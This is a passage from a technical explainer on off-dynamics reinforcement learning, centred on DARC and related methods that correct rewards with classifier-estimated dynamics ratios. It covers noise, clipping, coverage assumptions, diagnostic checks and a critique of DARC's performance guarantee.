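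For the other settings, Eysenbach and colleagues use batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0003, while Liu and colleagues use batches of 1,000, a learning rate of 0.001, five classifier updates per round, and a weight decay of 0.01, which discourages large network weights. Neither group claims its values would suit other tasks.

### Noise, clipping and extreme ratios

With equal batches, the classifiers train on the few reference transitions repeatedly, and a network of this size can memorize them. It would then assign every unfamiliar transition to the other world with high confidence. DARC counters this by adding Gaussian noise to the classifiers' inputs. On the robot arm, Eysenbach and colleagues got poor results with little or no noise, which they attribute to overfitting, and with too much noise, which they attribute to underfitting. They used a standard deviation of 1 throughout and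 did not tune it.

One of their smaller experiments shows what noise does to the ratio itself. An archer shoots at a target 70 metres away, and wind pushes the arrow sideways by a random amount f. In the outdoor source, f has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In the indoor target, it has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Both distributions are known, so the true log-ratio has a formula (ignoring a factor that stays close to 1 at these small angles):

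log p_target − log p_source = log(1/0.3) − f²/0.18 + (f − 1)²/2

For an average outdoor gust, f = 1, the value is −4.35. At f = 2 it is −20.5, and about one outdoor shot in six drifts further than that. Practically none would drift that far in 10,000 indoor shots, the number Eysenbach and colleagues collected. The classifier therefore has no indoor examples near f = 2, and its logit there depends on how the network extrapolates.

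Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the landing point alone would spread out the indoor shots and bring the log-ratio at f = 2 to about −1.3. The classifier could learn that value reliably, but it is the log-ratio for the two worlds with noise added. Noise therefore makes the estimate steadier but makes the correction too small where the worlds differ most.

The other safeguard is *clipping*, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. Liu and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10 and 20 on the correction and settled on 5. Recent reimplementations of DARA, a 2022 method that applies the correction to fixed datasets, use 10. A limit of 5 caps the likelihood ratio between the two worlds at e⁵ ≈ 148 in either direction, and a limit of 10 caps it at about 22,000. The clip should be applied to the difference of logits. If the datasets are very unequal, both logits can exceed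 the limit on the same side, and clipping each one first would make their difference zero.

In a deterministic simulator, each action has one outcome, so the true log-ratio is zero where the worlds agree and infinite where they differ. Liu and colleagues note that the usual overlap assumption may fail in such simulators for this reason, and they stress clipping the logits in this setting. Any finite penalty where the worlds differ comes from the network's smoothness, the noise and the clip. Raising the clipping limit from 5 to 10 can double the largest penalties, much as doubling the correction coefficient would, so the two settings need tuning together.

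### Accuracy is the wrong measure

A classifier can have the highest possible accuracy and still give a useless correction. In the counts example, the correct probability of "target" is 0.058 after a success and 0.357 after a slip. Both are below one half, so the most accurate prediction is always "source", which is right 90% of the time. A classifier that outputs 0.1 for every input has the same accuracy, but its correction is zero.

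The second classifier is even *calibrated*: of the transitions to which it gives a 10% chance of being from the target, 10% are. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because the correction needs the right probability for each transition. Cross-entropy on held-out data is a better guide. It is 0.282 nats for the correct classifier and 0.325 for the constant one. The gap of 0.043 nats is the average information that the next state gives about which world produced it, once the state and action are known. If a trained transition classifier does not have a lower held-out cross-entropy than the state-action classifier, either the worlds hardly differ on those data or the correction is mostly noise. In the archery task, Eysenbach and colleagues stopped training once the held-out loss had risen for three passes in a row. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues report how well calibrated their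 classifiers were on the robot tasks.

Errors in the two logits can also add up. If one is 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, the correction is off by 0.4, which is more than the average correction of 0.368 for action A. Even perfect fitting leaves sampling error. The true correction for a success is −0.588, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.10 with 100 target tries of A and about 0.32 with ten. A correction coefficient of 8, roughly the value needed for action A before the learner preferred the detour, also multiplies the error by 8.

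The archery numbers illustrate a known weakness of this approach. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly without learning how far apart they are, because predicted probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 give almost the same loss on source examples. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann proposed *telescoping* in 2020 to address this. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the two, trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and adds up the log-ratios. Each step is then small enough to estimate, but the method needs more classifiers, and their errors accumulate.

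### Estimates without the two classifiers

Xia and colleagues argue that a single classifier for the whole dataset is hard to train on limited target data. They group transitions with similar next states and train a separate classifier in each group to tell which world a state and action came from. This removes the need for the second classifier, but by Bayes' rule, the states and actions that lead to a given next state depend on how often each dataset visits them as well as on the dynamics. The estimate therefore again mixes these two effects unless the datasets visit states and actions equally often.

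DmC, a method from 2025, scores source transitions by nearest-neighbour distances and trains no classifier at all, so it has no classifier to overfit. In the textbook version of such a score, r_source and r_target are the distances from a transition to its k-th nearest neighbour in each dataset, and the estimated log-ratio of densities is

d · log( r_source / r_target ) + log( n_source / n_target )

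where d is the number of dimensions and the n's are the dataset sizes. The factor d is a problem. A transition of the simulated four-legged robot in Liu and colleagues' experiments has 230 coordinates, and taken literally the formula would turn a doubling of one distance into a change of 159 nats. Such scores are safer for ranking transitions than as rewards. The formula also describes whole transitions, so a log-ratio of dynamics would still require subtracting the same estimate for states and actions.

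Some selection rules use only the distance to the target data. *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (Xie, Chand and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to estimating the target's density with an extremely narrow kernel, which makes the estimate noisy, and ignoring the other dataset's density. The paper replaces the distance with a ratio of two smoother kernel density estimates, which raised the average success rates of three existing methods by 4.4 to 5.8% on a simulated benchmark. This ratio is over states and actions, so it corresponds only to the state-action classifier, and estimating it requires a low-dimensional representation.

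Xia and colleagues compared DmC and DARA directly. On the Half-Cheetah running robot with four levels of altered gravity, DARA's normalized scores were 9.6, 40.9, 30.5 and 32.4, and DmC's were 13.9, 42.2, 26.9 and 40.2. DmC scored higher at three levels, but by no more than about the spread between random seeds. DARA scored higher at the third level, by more than that spread. DmC also generates extra training data, so even a clear win would not have shown that its distances are better estimates.

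Learned dynamics models can generate new transitions to practise on, which a ratio cannot, but target data is again scarce. In *MOBODY*, Guo and colleagues point out that a model fitted to the pooled data mostly reproduces the source, whose transitions dominate the pool. Their model therefore encodes actions separately for the source and the target and shares everything else, because they assume that reaching the same next state takes a different action in each. They generate target transitions with it, but they still correct the rewards of the real source data with DARA's two classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues expected classification to be easier than prediction in high dimensions. Their results fit this, since two methods that learn dynamics models did well on their simpler robots and poorly on the one with 111 state variables.

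Another response is to measure a distance instead of the ratio. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, object that estimates based on the KL divergence can be ill-defined when one world allows outcomes that the other does not. They use *flow matching*, which trains a network to move random samples gradually until they follow a desired distribution. One flow turns random noise into next states of the data-rich world, and a second flow moves those states to next states of the data-poor world. They estimate the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, as the root-mean-square distance that the second flow moves its samples.

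For action A, suppose a success and a slip end one metre apart. Reducing the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5 moves 0.4 of the probability by one metre, which gives a distance of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If success were impossible in the target, the distance would be √0.9 ≈ 0.95, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. This stability is an advantage, but the measure depends on the units of the state, so doubling the gap between the outcomes doubles the distance and leaves the log-ratio unchanged. It also gives a single unsigned number for each state and action, so it doesn't provide separate values for a success and a slip or show in which world each outcome is more likely. It can be used to filter data or guide exploration, but it cannot replace the log-ratio in the derivation of the reward correction.

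Kong and colleagues report that their flow method averaged a return of 2193 over 27 robot tasks, against 1783 for H2O, which estimates the dynamics gap with a pair of classifiers. This comparison doesn't show which estimator is better, because the methods differ in other ways. A baseline that used all the data with no gap estimate also beat H2O, scoring 1920. Both that baseline and the flow method imitate the offline data during training, which H2O, as Kong and colleagues describe it, does not. The flow method also adds an exploration bonus that mattered in their tests. In a separate test of one part of their estimator, starting the second flow from the first flow's output gave clearly smaller prediction errors on held-out transitions than starting it from noise.

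*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this work as evidence that flows can measure the difference between two worlds as well as generate behaviour. *DADiff* (2026) similarly uses diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise step by step, and measures the mismatch by how far the generation paths for the two worlds diverge. A fairer test of all these estimators would use a task like the archery range, where the true ratio has a formula and researchers can check the estimates against it before training a policy.

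## Checking coverage before trusting the ratio

The two classifiers output a correction for any transition, even one unlike anything in either dataset. The correction's validity depends on *coverage*, the requirement that anything with positive probability in one world or dataset also has positive probability in the other. The method relies on three coverage conditions that fail in different ways, though papers usually state only one.

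### Three requirements

*Source coverage* means the source can produce every transition a good target policy would use. Without it, a learner in the source cannot practise the useful behaviour.

*Reference coverage* means that the reference world can produce the transitions the learner meets in practice. A transition that the reference world cannot produce gets a correction of log 0, or minus infinity.

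*Data overlap* means that the two datasets contain similar states and actions. Even datasets from identical worlds lack overlap if one contains only walking and the other only falling.

| Arrangement | Source coverage | Reference coverage | Data overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise in source, match target | Needed | Needed along good routes: source outcomes must be possible in the target | Needed |
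| Practise in target, match source | Not needed for practice, which happens in the target itself | Needed along good routes: target outcomes must be possible in the source | Needed |
| Weight source data by the ratio | Needed | Not needed, since an outcome impossible in the target gets weight zero | Needed |
| Effect of a violation | A useful behaviour cannot be practised | The penalty is minus infinity | Both classifiers saturate and their difference is noise |

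Adding two more actions to the running example shows how the first two columns differ. Action D gives a reward of 10 on success. It always fails in the source but succeeds nine times in ten in the target, where its expected reward is 9. A learner in the source sees only failures, each with a correction of log(0.1/1) = −2.30, so D scores −2.30 and the safe detour B scores 6. The correction is finite and accurate, so the user could not detect the problem from the classifiers' outputs.

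Action E gives a reward of 10 whether it lands on the left or the right. In the source, the two landings are equally likely, and in the target, E always lands on the right. The source can therefore produce every outcome that the target does. But half of E's source outcomes are impossible in the target, so its average correction is minus infinity and the learner chooses B instead.

### Which requirement the papers assume

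Eysenbach and colleagues assume strict source coverage, meaning that every transition with positive probability in the target also has positive probability in the source. They add that the converse need not hold. However, their objective contains KL(p_source ‖ p_target), which is finite only if the converse holds wherever the policy goes. Their remark is right to the extent that the policy can avoid transitions with zero probability in the target. For example, if an obstacle exists only in the target, the infinite penalty for passing through it leads the learner to go around it.

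The remark leaves out the case of action E, which satisfies both the stated assumption and the main theorem's other condition, that the best target policy earns a similar return in both worlds. The proof's step from similar returns to a small divergence for the best policy is invalid, because E earns 10 in both worlds and has an infinite divergence.

Liu and colleagues state the same assumption in almost the same words, but their learner practises in the target. In that setting, the assumption amounts to reference coverage, which is required for KL(p_target ‖ p_source) to be finite. Kang and colleagues' maze violates it where the learner pushes into the longer wall, but this is harmless because no good route includes that push.

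Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their cheetah-obstacle task violates their own condition. The target has a wall behind the running robot, and the robot can bounce off it only in the target. DARC still succeeded, probably because a good policy runs forward and doesn't need the bounce. They also say the method's main limitation is that the source dynamics must be "sufficiently stochastic". In their experience, the method worked best when the learner could complete the task in many ways in the source and only some of them failed in the target. If the source allows only one way and the target blocks it, the correction can discourage that way, but there is no alternative for the learner to adopt.

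Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, study what happens when source coverage fails. With full coverage, they bound the difference between a policy's returns in the two worlds by

γ · r_max / (1 − γ)² · √( 2 · E_target[ KL( p_target ‖ p_source ) ] )

where r_max is the largest reward. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from DARC's penalty, and it is infinite when the source lacks a target outcome. Their second bound therefore treats the missing outcomes separately. It multiplies the target probability of each one by the value of the state it leads to, so a missing outcome matters little if it is rare or leads nowhere valuable. Neither bound is much use as a test. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can never differ by more than 100, and the first bound exceeds 100 once the average divergence passes about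 0.00005 nats.

Le Pham Van and colleagues run experiments on four simulated robots, adding different random noise to the next state in the source and the target. On Ant and Hopper, the position noise is uniform, and the source's range covers 75%, 50% or 25% of the target's. They call these large, medium and small overlap, but the noise is drawn separately for each coordinate. With six position coordinates, the chance that the target's noise falls within the source's range on all six is about 18%, 1.6% or 0.02%.

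Both DARC and a baseline that uses the ratio as an importance weight performed significantly worse with the small overlap than with the large one. This fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of coverage. The experiment reduces the overlap by moving the target's noise further away, which also increases the average mismatch, so either change could explain the drop.

### Why deterministic simulators break the theory

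MuJoCo, the physics engine behind most of the robot tasks in this literature, is deterministic, so source coverage and reference coverage both fail if the next state differs at all between the two worlds. A joint that ends up a millionth of a degree away gets the same infinite penalty as a fall. On a robot with a disabled leg, every policy that walks may score minus infinity, so the learner cannot rank them.

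Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that MuJoCo may violate their assumption. They recommend clipping the discriminator's logits and tuning its gradient penalty, which keeps the output from changing too sharply. Both measures help adversarial training, but they don't change which transitions are possible.

A little randomness makes the penalty finite without making it reasonable. Suppose the next state is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both worlds, and the two means differ by 0.1. Then

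KL = 0.1² / (2σ²)

This is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on keeping a policy close to its training data, proves that the divergence between two normal distributions over actions can be arbitrarily large, even though both give every action positive probability. So it is not enough to check that nothing has probability zero.

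Reducing the correction coefficient doesn't help with an infinite penalty, since any positive multiple of infinity is still infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about training with pass-or-fail rewards, where the desired distribution gives failures zero probability, so tuning the coefficient can't make the divergence well defined. The paper points to the reversed divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which stays well defined as long as the learner gives everything some probability. However, using it requires samples of desired behaviour, which a learner in changed dynamics lacks.

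### Noise and clipping as hidden coefficients

The noise and clipping that keep the estimated penalty finite also set how strongly the correction counts.

For the two shifted normal distributions, the log-ratio at any given next state is proportional to 1/σ². Raising σ tenfold divides every correction by 100, exactly as a coefficient of 0.01 would. Clipping shrinks the large corrections instead:

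| Noise σ | Average penalty for a shift of 0.1 | After clipping at 5 | Fraction that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.001 |

The top row uses the amount of noise that Eysenbach and colleagues add to their classifiers' inputs. In an otherwise deterministic simulator, that noise reduces the penalty for a 0.1 shift to 0.005 nats per step, or 5 nats over a 1,000-step run.

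Unlike the effect of an explicit coefficient, the effect of added noise depends on the units of each coordinate. With noise of 1 metre, a shift of 0.1 metres adds a penalty of 0.005 nats. If the simulator records position in centimetres and the user still adds noise of 1, the same physical shift adds a penalty of 50 nats. Rescaling every coordinate to a similar range first avoids this problem, but the user must still decide how large a difference in each coordinate should matter.

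Clipping has a cruder effect because, when almost every mismatch exceeds the limit, the correction is either zero or at full strength. The robot then gets the same penalty whether its foot lands slightly off or it falls. *DADiff* criticizes classifiers for giving only "coarse distinctions between domains", and a clipped correction in a nearly deterministic simulator fits that description. If every action has a slightly different outcome in the two worlds, every action gets the full penalty. Daoudi and colleagues suspected this kind of failure in their experiments.

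The clipping limits also determine how large the correction can be relative to the learned reward. Liu and colleagues clip the discriminator's logit at 20 and the correction at 5, so with a coefficient of 1, the worst mismatch can cancel at most a quarter of the largest imitation reward. A published coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the noise, the clipping limits and how the inputs were scaled.

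### When demonstrations are the only source data

Liu and colleagues' 40 expert trajectories, at 1,000 steps each, contain 40,000 transitions, so the amount of source data is less of a problem than its content. The data show how the source responds to skilled actions in a steady gait and almost nothing else. An untrained learner stumbles and falls in states the expert never visited. The source's dynamics at those states are unknown, and a larger classifier or longer training cannot recover them.

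The task is nevertheless easy for both classifiers. A fall appears only in the learner's data, so both learn to output a probability of "target" close to 1. Suppose one outputs 0.9999 and the other 0.99999. Their logits are 9.2 and 11.5, so the correction has size 2.3, larger than the 1.609 for a slip in the running example. Raising the first output to 0.99999 would remove that correction but lower the loss on such an example by less than 0.0001, so training has almost no influence on the difference.

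DARC's residual design does not solve this. Where the state-action network's predictions are already certain, the second network gets almost no training signal, so its output there depends on what it learned at other states.

Thin coverage can make the correction misleading even where there is some overlap. Suppose the expert tried action A, the risky push, only once and succeeded, while the learner has 250 successes and 250 slips. Counting gives a correction of log(1/250) − log(1/500) = +0.69 for a success, close to the true +0.588. For a slip it gives minus infinity instead of the true −1.609, because the single demonstration contains no slips and so the estimate treats slipping as impossible in the source.

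With expert-only data, the correction is also hard to separate from the imitation reward. In Liu and colleagues' method, the state-action classifier and the discriminator both distinguish demonstrations from the learner's data by state and action, so their logits are equal if both fit perfectly. The reward adds the discriminator's logit and subtracts the state-action classifier's. At a coefficient of 1, the two cancel and leave only the transition classifier's logit, which amounts to ordinary adversarial imitation with the next state as an extra input. Imperfect fitting, clipping or another coefficient will make the two rewards differ, but the separate estimate of the dynamics adds less than it appears to.

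Overlap usually improves as the learner comes to resemble the expert, but only as far as the target dynamics allow. A robot with a disabled leg never reproduces the expert's leg movements, so a classifier can tell which world a sample came from by the limp leg, before seeing the next state. Delaying the correction until the learner is competent, as DARC does for its first 100,000 steps, gives the classifiers better data but cannot remove that limit. Kang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by occasionally running the learner's own policy in the demonstrator's world, which requires access to that world.

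### Checks to run before training

Four easy checks reveal most coverage problems. They require some transitions from each world, including practice data from the kind of policy that will start training. Any held-out set should consist of whole trajectories, because neighbouring steps are so similar that a random split lets the classifiers score well by memorizing.

1. **Held-out loss of each classifier.** With equal batches, a classifier that cannot tell the datasets apart has an average loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 per example. A state-action loss near that value means good overlap, and one near zero means almost none. The transition classifier's loss matters only in comparison with it.

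2. **Share of saturated logits.** Count the practice transitions on which each classifier is more than 99.9% certain, which corresponds to a logit beyond about 7 in either direction. If both classifiers are certain about most of them, the corrections are noise. If only the transition classifier is, the data overlap but the outcomes differ sharply, as in a deterministic simulator. The penalty then has a real cause, but the noise and the clip determine its size. A certain state-action classifier alongside an uncertain transition classifier points to a training fault, since the second has all the inputs of the first.

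3. **Overlap of visited states and actions.** For each practice state and action, measure the distance to the nearest one in the reference data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this distance to measure how far a learned model's predictions stray from its training data. A raw distance means little by itself, so rescale the coordinates and compare it with the typical distance from a held-out reference example to the rest of the reference data. Unlike the classifiers' losses, this check shows *which* practice data lack neighbours. It becomes less informative as the number of coordinates grows, because all distances then tend to look alike.

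4. **A dataset split against itself.** Divide the trajectories from one world into two parts, label one of them "target", and run the whole procedure. The true correction is zero everywhere, so whatever comes out is error. The part with the false label should be as small as the scarcer of the two real datasets.

In the running example, suppose the last check relabels 100 of the 900 source tries of action A. The estimated correction for a slip will typically be off by about 0.32, so a real correction of 1.609 is easy to distinguish from error. With only 10 relabelled tries, 35% of splits would leave no slips in the relabelled part, and the estimate would be infinite. A good result on this check is not evidence that data from the two worlds overlap, because two parts of one dataset overlap automatically.

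None of the four checks can detect a failure of source coverage like the one for action D, where the source data contain no successes. If the target data include a success, the transition classifier may label it "target" with high confidence, so high-reward target transitions with saturated logits are worth inspecting by hand. If nobody has tried D in the target, only knowledge of the task can help.

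### Remedies and what they cost

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the source dynamics if they are not stochastic enough. Adding noise to the source alone improves source coverage but worsens reference coverage. For example, two normal distributions with σ = 0.01 and means 0.1 apart have a divergence of 50 nats in either direction. Raising only the source's σ to 0.1 lowers KL(p_target ‖ p_source) to 2.3 nats, so the source covers the target far better. But it raises KL(p_source ‖ p_target), which is DARC's average penalty, to 97 nats, because the source now produces many outcomes that the target almost never does. The learner also practises in noisier dynamics than it will face, which can make it overcautious.

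Eysenbach and colleagues also suggest combining several source worlds, such as simulators with different amounts of friction. Ten deterministic simulators still allow only ten next states for each action, and the target's next state will normally fall between them. The ensemble therefore needs continuously varying parameters or added noise. Someone also has to choose which parameters to vary. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts policies for legged robots, notes that the target's dynamics may lie outside the chosen family. Widening the family makes this less likely, but then more of the training happens in worlds unlike the target.

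Running varied policies in the source improves data overlap. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it causes wear and carries risk, and it is impossible when only recorded demonstrations are available. Purely random actions tend to cover states near the start but few of those a competent policy visits. *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators* (2024) addresses this by training a generator to produce states like those in a fixed dataset, restarting the simulator from them, and acting with a mixture of random actions and the current policy. The method requires training another adversarial network, and it matches only the restart states to the dataset.

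**Querying the source directly.** When the source is a simulator that the user can set to any state, the user can get more exact overlap by running it on the states and actions from the target data. The two datasets would then differ only in the next state, so the state-action classifier would have no difference to detect. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* feeds chosen states and actions to MuJoCo to obtain the true next states, and reports that MuJoCo accepted nearly everything except extremely large values. Kong and colleagues do something similar with a learned model, taking states and actions from the data-poor world and generating the other world's next states with a flow. This also makes the states and actions match, but the generated next states are guesses where the original data has no coverage.

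**Mixed transitions.** Le Pham Van and colleagues extend the source data with artificial transitions, made by averaging the state, action, reward and next state of a source transition with those of a target transition. The averages use random weights that mostly favour one of the two. This produces outcomes that the source could not, and removing the mixing clearly lowered performance on most of their robots, especially at medium and small overlap. They warn that some mixtures describe transitions that the target could never produce. For example, averaging a path to the left of a post with a path to its right gives a path through the post. To reduce this risk, they first use the classifiers' ratio to resample the source data in favour of transitions that look likely in the target, so the mixing also depends on that ratio.

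## Practising in the source world with a corrected reward

Once the two datasets overlap well enough, the simplest way to use the ratio is to train a policy in the source on the corrected reward and then run it in the target. DARC does this with a given reward. That reward could be learned, but the published evidence for DARC comes from tasks with a known reward.

### One cycle of DARC

In the training loop described with the classifiers, Eysenbach and colleagues take ten source steps for every target step, update both classifiers, correct the source rewards and improve the policy. The policy learns only from the source transitions. DARC uses the target transitions only to train the classifiers, so it does not need their rewards.

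In the running example, the corrected reward is 10 − 0.588 = 9.41 when action A succeeds and 0 + 1.61 = 1.61 when it slips. Soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, uses these rewards to update its estimate of each action's long-run value and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values.

DARC recomputes the correction with the latest classifiers, so the same stored transition can get a different reward later in training. When training ends, the user discards the classifiers and runs the policy in the target world.

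Eysenbach and colleagues used a default ratio of ten source steps per target step and did not tune it. On one task, they saw a large benefit from raising the ratio to 30 and to 100. They did not run 300 and 1,000 long enough to draw a conclusion.

### Starting from a learned reward

If the demonstrations come from the source, the user first runs AIRL there, keeps the state-only part g and discards the shaping part h. Training a fresh policy on g in the source is a useful check at this point, because correcting for dynamics cannot fix a reward that already fails there. The user then freezes g and runs DARC with g(s) as the reward. Finally, the user evaluates the policy in the target on the true task, since a high score on g may only reflect a flaw in g.

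If AIRL ran at temperature 1, g is in nats, so a correction coefficient of 1 is a reasonable starting value. AIRL recovers g only up to a constant. This constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, but it can favour longer or shorter episodes when lengths vary.

The correction can also push the policy to places where g is unreliable. AIRL fits g on states that the expert or the AIRL learner visited. If a longer wall in the target makes DARC's policy take a wider path, AIRL may not have fitted g on states along that path, in which case g's values there are extrapolated.

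DARC can choose the wrong action even when AIRL recovers the reward g exactly. A slightly random version of the earlier three-state example, in which a shaped reward fails when two actions swap their effects, shows how. Action a reaches the good state with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, and action b does the reverse. The reward is +1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, so in the source a averages 0.8 and b averages −0.8. Both actions have a divergence of 1.76 nats, so the correction lowers their scores equally and DARC chooses a, whatever the coefficient. In the target, a averages −0.8 and b averages 0.8, so an agent trained there on the same reward would have chosen b.

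A brief literature search found no test of DARC on a reward learned beforehand, but it could easily have missed one. The closest experiment is by Kang and colleagues, who learn the reward and the policy together while practising in the target. One of their baselines instead runs AIRL in the demonstrator's world, then trains a new policy on g in the target without a correction. Their own method did far better than this baseline in the maze and on a four-legged robot with its hind-leg joints disabled, and about as well on Half-Cheetah with two joints disabled.

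The comparison, however, put the baseline, AIRL, at a disadvantage. Kang and colleagues gave AIRL only as many steps in the demonstrator's world as their own method took there, one for every 30 or 100 steps in the target. They acknowledge that this was too few to produce an informative reward, even with 30 or 100 times as many gradient updates. The result mostly measures how much a badly learned reward hurts performance, and gives little evidence about whether a well-learned one would have needed the correction.

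### The experiments of 2020

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated robot tasks with known rewards.

| Task | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reacher | Arm with seven joints | One joint ignores its commands |
| Broken cheetah | Intact Half-Cheetah | One joint ignores its commands |
| Broken ant | Intact four-legged robot | One joint ignores its commands |
| Cheetah obstacle | Open ground, with reward for running in either direction | A wall about 3 metres behind the start |

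For each broken robot, the joint was chosen as the one whose failure most hurt a source-trained policy, compared with a policy trained in the target. In the obstacle task, running backwards is easier to learn than running forwards, so a policy trained on open ground runs backwards towards the wall.

They compared DARC with eight baselines. Four used ordinary reinforcement learning: training in the source, training in the target, training in the target with ten times as many updates per step, and training in the source followed by fine-tuning in the target. The other four were importance weighting of source samples, MATL, and two methods that learn a dynamics model, PETS and MBPO.

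On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the level that ordinary target training eventually reached, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. It also beat MATL on all four. Its advantage over simpler methods was less consistent, since fine-tuning did as well on the broken reacher and the broken cheetah, and target training with extra updates worked well on the reacher. The reduction in experience counts only target steps. DARC took 10 source steps for each of those, or 30 on the obstacle task, which is worthwhile when the source is a simulator. These results again come from learning curves with three random seeds per task.

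Tracking the correction during training on the broken reacher gives better evidence of why DARC works. During an initial phase of uncorrected training, the average correction fell steadily because the policy was learning to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once the correction was added to the reward, it rose, reaching about zero after roughly a million steps. The policy's reward in the target began to improve only when the correction was added.

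The last experiment used a humanoid robot and a task reward of zero. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, as if the robot practised on cushions, while target episodes ended when it fell. Because the rule for ending an episode is part of the dynamics, the correction penalizes transitions in which the robot has fallen and the episode continues, which can occur only in the source. DARC's policy stayed upright for nearly the whole episode. The baselines fell at once, but their reward of zero did not favour staying upright. The experiment shows that the correction alone can produce useful behaviour, but not how well it would work when the task reward favours risky movement.

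### The guarantee and its size

Eysenbach and colleagues' main theorem bounds how much DARC can lose. Let ε be the divergence limit from the constrained form of the objective, and let R_max be the largest return of any run, including the entropy bonus. The theorem is

DARC's return in the target ≥ best possible return in the target − 4 · R_max · √(ε/2)

where both returns include the entropy bonus.

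In the running example, without the bonus, DARC chooses action A, so ε is 0.368. No run earns more than 10, which makes the permitted loss

4 · 10 · √(0.368/2) ≈ 17.2

The actual loss is 1, because A earns 5 in the target and the safe detour B earns 6. A guarantee of losing no more than 17 is useless here because rewards run from 0 to 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. Since rewards are never negative, we can halve the bound to 8.6, which is still far above the actual loss of 1.

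For tasks with non-negative returns, the original bound is informative only if ε is below 0.125 nats over the whole run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the two worlds would have to differ by less than 0.000125 nats per step on average along DARC's path. The broken-joint tasks can come close to this, because a policy that sends no command to the broken joint behaves identically in both worlds. A change in gravity or friction is much less likely to, because it affects every step.

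### The gap in the proof

The theorem assumes that the best target policy earns a similar return in both worlds, to within 2 · R_max · √(ε/2). The proof then runs as follows:

1. DARC's policy has the highest source return, entropy included, of all policies whose total divergence is at most ε.
2. Any policy within that limit earns nearly the same return in both worlds, again to within 2 · R_max · √(ε/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions' probabilities can differ when their KL divergence is small.
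3. By the assumption, the best target policy is also within the limit.
4. DARC's policy therefore earns at least as much in the source as the best target policy does.
5. Moving each of the two policies from the source to the target changes its return by at most 2 · R_max · √(ε/2), which gives the factor of 4.

The third step is wrong. Similar transitions imply similar returns, but similar returns do not imply similar transitions.

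Action E from the discussion of coverage earns 10 wherever it lands but has an infinite divergence. It is the best action in the target and satisfies the assumption, yet DARC chooses B and loses 4. The theorem itself is therefore false as stated, because B has zero divergence, so ε can be arbitrarily small and the theorem would put the loss near zero.

The actual loss can exceed the permitted loss even when the correction is finite. Suppose the action lands on the left with probability 0.999999 in the source and 0.000001 in the target, so that every outcome is possible in both worlds. The action's average correction is −13.8, and a maximum-entropy learner chooses it about once in 18,000 tries. That makes ε about 0.00075 and the permitted loss about 0.8, but the actual loss is still about 4.

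One can repair the argument by assuming directly that the best target policy has a divergence of at most ε when it runs in the source. Guo and colleagues describe DARC's assumption in this stronger form and call it stringent. It is also hard to check, because ε comes from DARC's solution and the best target policy is unknown.

Guo and colleagues try to bound the loss without this assumption, but two quantities remain that they cannot bound trivially. One is the divergence between the best target policy's runs in the two worlds, and the other is the difference between that policy's choice of actions and DARC's. A bound that uses only divergences avoids the second quantity. Let K_DARC and K_best be the total divergences of DARC's policy and the best target policy. DARC's policy maximizes source return minus divergence, so the best target policy can out-earn it in the source by at most K_best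 − K_DARC. Adding the cost of moving both policies to the target gives

loss ≤ 2 · R_max · ( √(K_best/2) + √(K_DARC/2) ) + K_best − K_DARC

For the choice between A and B, this is about 8.2. For action E, K_best is infinite, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

### Why good practice runs need not mean good deployment

DARC trains the policy so that its runs in the source resemble the best runs in the target. Guo and colleagues mainly object that the user will run the policy in the target, where the same actions produce different runs.

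In Eysenbach and colleagues' archery task, for example, the wind outdoors pushes the arrow about a metre to one side on average, so the best angle is −0.8 degrees. Indoors it is 0. Changing the angle shifts the landing point but not the distribution of gusts, so every angle has the same divergence, 9.4 nats. Subtracting 9.4 from every angle's average score doesn't change their ranking, so −0.8 degrees still has the best average corrected reward. Outdoors, shots at that angle land around the centre, as a good indoor archer's would indoors, but indoors they land about a metre to the side.

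The published plot nevertheless shows the corrected reward favouring an angle that works indoors. Eysenbach and colleagues made the plot by taking the logarithm of the average *exponential* of the corrected reward, which equals the risk-seeking measure in the target. They report that the ordinary mean, which DARC maximizes, "did not yield meaningful results". The plot therefore shows that the estimated ratio is informative, but not whether DARC would choose the right angle.

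Guo and colleagues measured the gap between source and target scores on simulated robots by reversing the broken-joint design, disabling a joint in the source and leaving the target intact. On Half-Cheetah, the DARC policy scored 6995 in the source and 4133 in the target, while a policy trained directly in the target scored 8543. In the original design, with the joint broken in the target, they found almost no drop, because the policy learned to send that joint a command near zero.

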